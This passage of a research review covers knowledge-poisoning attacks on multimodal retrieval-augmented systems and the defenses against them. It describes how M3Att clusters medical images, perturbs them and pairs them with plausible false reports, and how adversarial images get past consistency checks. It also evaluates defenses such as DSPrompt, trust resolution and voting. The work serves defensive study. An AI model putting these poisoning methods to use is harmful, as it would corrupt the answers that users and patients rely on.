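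The paper considers three methods for an attacker without access to either model: asking a commercial model to draw a suitable image, optimizing an image on other models in the hope that it transfers, or optimizing it on a set of models at once. These methods had some success in targeted attacks but failed in the universal setting. An image generator can draw a convincing page about one question, but no ordinary page is relevant to every question, and a perturbation can overcome this only by exploiting a particular encoder. In the earlier version of the paper, an image optimized on several retrievers and generators together worked across the generators but much less well across the retrievers, and still failed against ColPali and GME.

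### Medical images and unknown questions

The globalized attack assumes that the attacker has the users' questions, and the universal attack assumes that the attacker has a sample of similar ones. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents M3Att, an attack that requires neither but does require a sample of the knowledge base. M3Att targets systems that compare a patient's image with stored images and pass the closest match, with its report, to the generator.

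Medical images of one type look much alike, so a chest X-ray has many close neighbors among the clean entries, and an arbitrary poisoned image can't easily outrank them. But the images also fall into a limited number of recurring patterns that an attacker can target. M3Att sorts the sample into 40 clusters and averages the embeddings of the images nearest each center. For each cluster, it then applies a bounded perturbation to a real medical image to move its embedding toward that average. This produces 40 poisoned entries, less than 1% of the knowledge base. In a case study, this optimization raised the share of questions with a poisoned image in the top five results from 0.01% to 5%.

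Yang and colleagues argue that generators tend to use their own medical knowledge to reject or correct blatant errors, so they have a language model rewrite the real reports with false but clinically plausible details. The rewritten reports misstate how severe a finding is, replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar and is about as common, or change the recommended follow-up.

On IU-XRay, a set of chest X-rays with reports, a CLIP retriever ranked a poisoned entry first for 32.56% of questions and in the top five for 75.87%. In the main tests, the generator received only the top entry. Poisoning lowered performance by 8.78% on average across five generators, five datasets and four kinds of task. M3Att did more damage than an adapted text-only attack in most tests, and removing either the image optimization or the false text weakened it.

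Results differ greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Yang and colleagues rescale accuracy so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. With a SigLIP retriever, GPT-5's score on yes-or-no questions about IU-XRay fell only slightly, from 91.84% to 90.96%. On CRC100k, a task of classifying tissue images, it fell from 95.13% to 85.82%. The poisoned system still did better than GPT-5 without retrieval, which scored 88.28% on IU-XRay and 45.39% on CRC100k. GPT-4o had the same CRC100k scores as GPT-5 before and after poisoning, so both models may have copied the label of the retrieved entry.

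Yang and colleagues also report scores on only the questions for which the retriever returned a poisoned entry. GPT-4o scored 61.50% on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 89.64% on all questions before poisoning, and its score on CRC100k dropped to chance. GPT-5 still scored 87.44% on the yes-or-no questions, down from 93.90%. The poisoned subset may have been harder from the start, which could explain some of these gaps. But GPT-5's high score suggests that a strong model can often answer correctly despite a plausible false report.

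M3Att's attacker may also need more access than the black-box label suggests. When the attacker lacks the encoder's parameters, the method makes small random changes to an image and measures how each one affects the image's similarity to the target. That requires similarity scores or embeddings from the encoder, which a medical assistant that returns only written answers wouldn't provide. The attacker also needs a sample of the knowledge base. Yang and colleagues suggest extracting it by querying the system, which would fail if the system didn't reveal the entries it retrieved.

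Two doctoral candidates in medicine tried to find the false reports among 200 texts, as a test of whether people would notice them. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were false with the share of false texts that were flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect result. Their average score was 0.09 when two of the texts were false and 0.49 when 20 were. Part of the difference arises because a few false alarms lower F1 much more when there are only two false texts to find. Experienced radiologists who could see the images might do better than the candidates, who read only the text.

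## Defenses and how well they work

Every defense relies on a difference between poisoned and genuine entries, such as altered pixels or a caption that doesn't fit its image. A defense fails when an attacker's entries lack that difference. Operators can apply defenses when an entry arrives, when the system searches, or when the model writes its answer.

### Checks on entries

The simplest check compares an entry's image J with its caption C. The operator computes cos(E_I(J), E_T(C)) and rejects the entry if the value is too low. Builders of large image-text datasets often use this filter. Ha and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of genuine entries and found that the filter caught 0% of the poisoned entries in both their localized and globalized attacks.

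A false caption that matches its image passes the check because the check measures only whether the two agree, not whether they are true. In the localized attack, the attacker generates the image from the false caption, so if the caption puts a stone lion on the fountain, the image shows one. Such a pair may match better than a genuine photograph with a loosely worded caption, which would explain why the check flagged fewer poisoned entries than genuine ones. In the globalized attack, the optimization moves the image toward the text embeddings, which also raises its similarity to its caption.

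Ha and colleagues also tried a detector that combines perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, with feature squeezing, which blurs an image or reduces its color depth and measures how much a model's output changes. The combined detector worked about as well as flagging 5% of everything at random. With the threshold again set for 5% false alarms, it caught 10.4% of the black-box localized attack, 7.2% of the version optimized against the retriever, and 3.2% to 4.0% of the globalized attack.

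In the caption-only attack, the attacker already applies the consistency check by choosing only captions that meet a minimum similarity τ. When Edemacu and Shokri plotted the similarity scores of clean and poisoned captions on MultimodalQA, the two distributions largely overlapped for every retriever. Any threshold strict enough to stop most of the poisoned captions would therefore also reject many clean ones.

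Liang and colleagues tested defenses on 180 of their edited images, which carry no false text. TruFor, which detects traces of image forgery, blocked 3.89% of them. Its average score was 0.11, far below its threshold of 0.5. In a second test, GPT-5.4 captioned each image, one model screened the caption for malicious instructions, and another checked the caption's claims against the web. This blocked only 22.78% of the images, because the captions usually left out the altered detail.

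The same text check blocked every PoisonedEye entry in the sample because those entries contain explicit instructions to the generator. It also often blocked entries from PoisonedRAG and the localized attack, which state their false claims in words. Unlike the consistency check, it compares an entry with outside facts, so it could help when the false claim is in the text. Its value also depends on how many genuine entries it would block.

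An entry built to match every question may be detectable from the position of its embedding. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) studied a text-only system with 60 military policy rules in three categories. The poisoned rules mixed vocabulary from all three categories to match as many commands as possible, which left their embeddings about equally far from each category's center. A detector that looked for this pattern, together with a standard anomaly detector, kept all poisoned rules away from the model, even when they made up 25% of the collection. But Solanki and colleagues designed the detector around their own attack, and most image collections aren't divided into such clear categories. An entry aimed at one question also wouldn't show the pattern.

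### Changes to the question and the search

*Poisoned-MRAG* tests four kinds of defense against both forms of its attack. The table gives results before and after each defense. The tests of separate image and text searches used only 20 questions, so each question counts for five percentage points.

| Defense and dataset | Clean-label success | Dirty-label success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
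| Paraphrasing, InfoSeek | 94% to 74% | 98% to 95% | — |
| Paraphrasing, OVEN | 88% to 87% | 96% to 95% | — |
| Duplicate removal, InfoSeek | 94% to 94% | 98% to 54% | — |
| Duplicate removal, OVEN | 88% to 88% | 96% to 78% | — |
| Search by image only, InfoSeek | 95% to 60% | 100% to 85% | 95% to 35% |
| Search by text only, InfoSeek | 95% to 75% | 100% to 40% | 95% to 15% |
| Both searches, results merged, InfoSeek | 95% to 65% | 100% to 85% | 95% to 60% |
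| Image purification, OVEN | 66 points lower | 4 points lower | 82% to 70% |

Paraphrasing uses a model to reword the question before the search, which helps only if the poisoned text depends on the question's exact wording. The user's image stays the same, so a dirty-label copy of it still matches perfectly. Paraphrasing also did little in systems where users ask in words alone. Ha and colleagues found that the localized attack's success on MultimodalQA fell from 56.8% to 51.2%, and Edemacu and Shokri found that the caption-only attack's highest rate fell from 91.6% to 87.1%. Encoders place sentences with the same meaning close together, so a good paraphrase barely changes the question's embedding.

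Duplicate removal computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each image file and keeps only one entry per hash. It removes nothing from the clean-label attack, which uses a different image in each entry. The dirty-label attack uses five copies of one image, so only one entry remains. That entry was still among the three retrieved for every question, and it changed the answer to the attacker's for 54% of questions on InfoSeek and 78% on OVEN. The hash used, SHA-256, matches only identical files, so slightly different copies would escape deletion.

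Searching by image or text alone prevents an entry from combining a good image match with a good text match, but it also removes information needed to find genuine matches. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 15% even without an attack. Merging the results of separate image and text searches preserved more accuracy, but the dirty-label attack still succeeded 85% of the time.

Purification removes fine pixel patterns from each image, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to restore the picture. This nearly disabled the clean-label attack, whose images depend on such patterns, but hardly affected the dirty-label attack, whose images are ordinary photographs. Processing OVEN's 335,135 images took about 23 hours on four A100 graphics processors, or roughly one processor-second per image. *Poisoned-MRAG* treats this processing time as a serious obstacle, but an operator would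 need to process each image only once. The 12-point loss of accuracy is probably the bigger drawback.

### A hardened retriever

DSPrompt, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, changes how the retriever embeds entries. A genuine entry scores high because it is relevant, while a perturbed one scores high because small pixel changes can shift an embedding a long way. Making the encoder less sensitive to such changes should remove the perturbed entry's advantage.

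The method keeps the existing parameters of the image and text encoders fixed and inserts a few soft prompts at every layer. Soft prompts are lists of numbers that the encoder processes as if they were extra pieces of the input. They influence the rest of the input at that layer, and the encoder drops them before the next layer. Each layer gets one soft prompt in the lower third of the encoder, two in the middle third and four in the upper third. In total, the soft prompts add less than 1% to the number of parameters.

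Training alternates between a simulated attacker and the defense. Write θ for the soft prompts, s_θ(Q, e) for the similarity between question Q and entry e under the modified encoder, and e⁺ for the clean entry that the original retriever ranks first. Each training step has two parts:

1. The simulated attacker builds a poisoned entry ẽ against the current encoder. It picks the text most similar to the question from a pool of false texts, then perturbs an ordinary image, within a fixed limit, to maximize s_θ(Q, ẽ).
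2. The defense adjusts θ to raise the score of e⁺ relative to ẽ and to entries that belong to other questions.

The main term that the defense minimizes is

−log [ exp(s_θ(Q, e⁺)/t) / ( exp(s_θ(Q, e⁺)/t) + Σ exp(s_θ(Q, e)/t) ) ],

where the sum runs over the poisoned and unrelated entries and t is a constant. The term is small when e⁺ scores well above all of them. A further term penalizes any movement of clean embeddings away from their original positions, to protect ordinary retrieval. This is a min-max scheme: the attacker maximizes the poisoned entry's score, and the defense minimizes the resulting loss. Because the attacker starts afresh at each step, the defense can't simply memorize a fixed set of poisoned entries. After training, the operator embeds the whole knowledge base again and searches it as before.

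Liu and colleagues compare DSPrompt with one other defense, RoCLIP, which was originally a method for training encoders on untrusted data. Here it pairs each retrieved image with the text in the database that fits it best, replacing any text that doesn't fit its image.

| Attack and dataset | Success with no defense | With RoCLIP | With DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye's class attack, Places365 | 81.15% | 26.03% | 6.66% |
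| PoisonedEye's class attack, ImageNet | 62.67% | 32.30% | 4.40% |
| Globalized attack, WebQA | 87% | 38% | 0.64% |
| Clean-label attack, InfoSeek | 60% | 58% | 12% |

On Places365, the average similarity of poisoned entries to the questions fell from 0.68 to 0.53, while the average for clean entries fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. Adding ten poisoned entries instead of one made almost no difference. The clean-label attack was the hardest to stop. Its entries still ranked first for 18% of questions, although the paper's discussion states that this rate fell to single digits on all four benchmarks.

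DSPrompt also slows queries and can lower retrieval quality. A query took 6.67 seconds instead of 3.60, or 1.85 times as long, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the added time as negligible. RoCLIP took 3.08 times as long. Liu and colleagues measure retrieval quality as the retrieved entries' total similarity to the question under the original encoder, divided by the total for the original results. This ratio stayed near 99% for the class attack but fell to 92.88% on InfoSeek and 69.54% on WebQA. On InfoSeek, 70% of answers matched those from a clean system and 12% were the attacker's, so about 18% changed in some other way.

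The tests also cover a narrower range of attacks than the table suggests. Only the captions of retrieved entries reached the generator, so a false image could affect retrieval but couldn't mislead the generator directly. A dirty-label copy of the user's photograph contains no perturbation for the defense to suppress, and neither do Liang and colleagues' edited images. These images resemble what the user is asking about, so a retriever that demoted them would probably also demote genuine photographs of the same subject. The training might still teach the retriever to recognize suspicious text in a dirty-label entry, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that attack.

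Text may also explain part of the success against the globalized attack, which was reportedly unseen during training. One template in the pool of false texts used for training nearly repeats the caption that Ha and colleagues wrote for that attack. The retriever could therefore have learned to rank text with that wording lower, so the drop to 0.64% is weaker evidence of protection against new attacks than it first appears.

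None of the test attackers knew about DSPrompt. According to the appendix, Liu and colleagues generated the poisoned entries with each attack's original procedure, so nobody optimized them against the defended encoder. For PoisonedEye they used a stronger version, but its designers had adapted it to RoCLIP. That version adds a term that keeps the poisoned text close to the poisoned image:

minimize (1 − β) ‖f(Q) − g(P)‖² + β ‖E_I(J) − E_T(C)‖²,

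where P is the poisoned entry with image J and text C, and β sets the balance between retrieval and consistency. PoisonedEye's designers found that RoCLIP reduced this version's success by only 38.11%. The simulated attacker in DSPrompt's training does adapt to the defense, which may make it harder to evade. Whether it would withstand a real attacker who has the defended encoder's parameters remains unknown.

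### Defenses when the model writes its answer

If the search returns a poisoned entry, genuine entries returned with it might still lead the generator to the correct answer. Liang and colleagues tested this on 180 cases in which their edited image ranked first, giving the generators three images instead of one. The attack's average success rate fell from 70.6% to 63.1%, with drops of 3.3 to 11.1 points depending on the generator. The other images came from a general photograph collection and probably didn't show the detail in question, so they provided little evidence against the edited image.

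In *Poisoned-MRAG*, retrieving more entries than the attacker had added sharply reduced the clean-label attack's success rate, but the dirty-label attack's success rate stayed above 80%. When the attacker added ten poisoned entries per question instead of five, both attacks kept poison retrieval rates and success rates near 100% at every retrieval size tested.

A system can also decide which sources to trust. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) describes one such method, source-aware trust resolution. The model writes three answers: one from its own knowledge, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text and an image together. Another model call rates how reliable the evidence is and proposes which answer to use. In Field-Selector, the version that scored highest overall, a fixed rule selects the answer written from the model's own knowledge whenever the text is rated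 weak, suspicious or conflicting.

They tested it on their own benchmark, QIMG-7, which has 110 factual questions that take several sentences to answer. Each question is paired with clean or false text and either a clean image or one of seven kinds of misleading image. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 1 against trusted evidence.

| Method | Clean text | False text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
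| Model's own knowledge | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text and image, no defense | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| TextTrust, which checks only the text | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

When the text was false, Field-Selector fell back on the model's own knowledge 98.9% of the time, so it recovered roughly the score of a model with no retrieval. On questions that a model can't answer without retrieval, like those Ha and colleagues used, falling back would stop the attacker's answer but wouldn't give the user the right one.

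QIMG-7 is also a weak test of defenses against false images. With clean text, misleading images changed the average score by at most 2.6 points, and the models that choose between answers receive image captions and titles but no pixels. Field-Selector's lead over TextTrust, which ignores images, was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Field-Selector needs three extra model calls, while TextTrust needs one. Field-Selector also depends on how well a model judges evidence. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it lowered the score on false text from 0.376 to 0.255.

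Another option is to train the generator to judge each retrieved entry before it answers. *VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for this, in which a model writes out an analysis of every retrieved sample before answering. The proportion of helpful and harmful samples varies, but the harmful ones represent the errors of an imprecise retriever. An entry that an attacker has tailored to the question may be harder to reject.

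Noticing a problem may not be enough either. In text-only tests for *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious passages. The attack's success rate fell from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes endorsed the false claim even after noting a contradiction. In their own system, one model extracts individual claims from the retrieved passages, others check them against claims from different sources, and the model that writes the answer receives only the approved claims, never the passages. This reduced the attack's success rate from 27.5% to 2.1% across five datasets, but the system answered only 60% of questions when there was no attack. When several poisoned documents supported one another, they got past the cross-checking 70.3% of the time.

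IRAG, which Ruikun Luo and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, applies a similar idea to image-text entries. According to Liang and colleagues, it isolates the retrieved entries to limit the influence of poisoned text. Liu and colleagues say it needs several redundant references for each question, which a collection may not have for an obscure subject.

RobustRAG, a 2024 defense for text by Xiang and colleagues, uses isolation to give a mathematical guarantee. The generator answers from each retrieved passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. In the simplest form, each passage has one vote. Suppose the attacker controls m of the retrieved passages, a clean passages lead to the correct answer, and b clean passages lead to the most common wrong answer. In the worst case, all m poisoned passages support that wrong answer, so the correct one is certain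 to win if

a > b + m.

The attacker can't break this guarantee by writing more persuasive text, because each poisoned passage still has only one vote. But if most retrieved passages are poisoned, m is larger than the number of clean passages and the condition can't hold, as Solanki and colleagues also point out. In PoisonedRAG's default test, all five retrieved passages could be poisoned, leaving no correct votes. Even one poisoned passage can force a tie if only one clean passage contains the answer.

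*Cordon-MAS* compared defenses using one poisoned document and ten retrieved passages, conditions that should favor voting. RobustRAG reduced the attack's average success rate from 27.5% to 14.3%, but the attack still succeeded 44% of the time on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. TrustRAG, which groups similar texts to find suspicious ones and then has the model compare them with its own knowledge, reduced the average only to 26.0%, perhaps because a single poisoned document gives it no suspicious group to find.

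Voting would be harder to use in many of the multimodal systems described earlier because they give the generator only one or two entries. If the only entry is poisoned, there are no clean entries to outvote it, and one poisoned entry out of two is enough to force a tie. To outvote one poisoned entry, the system would have to retrieve at least two clean entries that each contain the answer, which is unlikely when a question depends on a single photograph.
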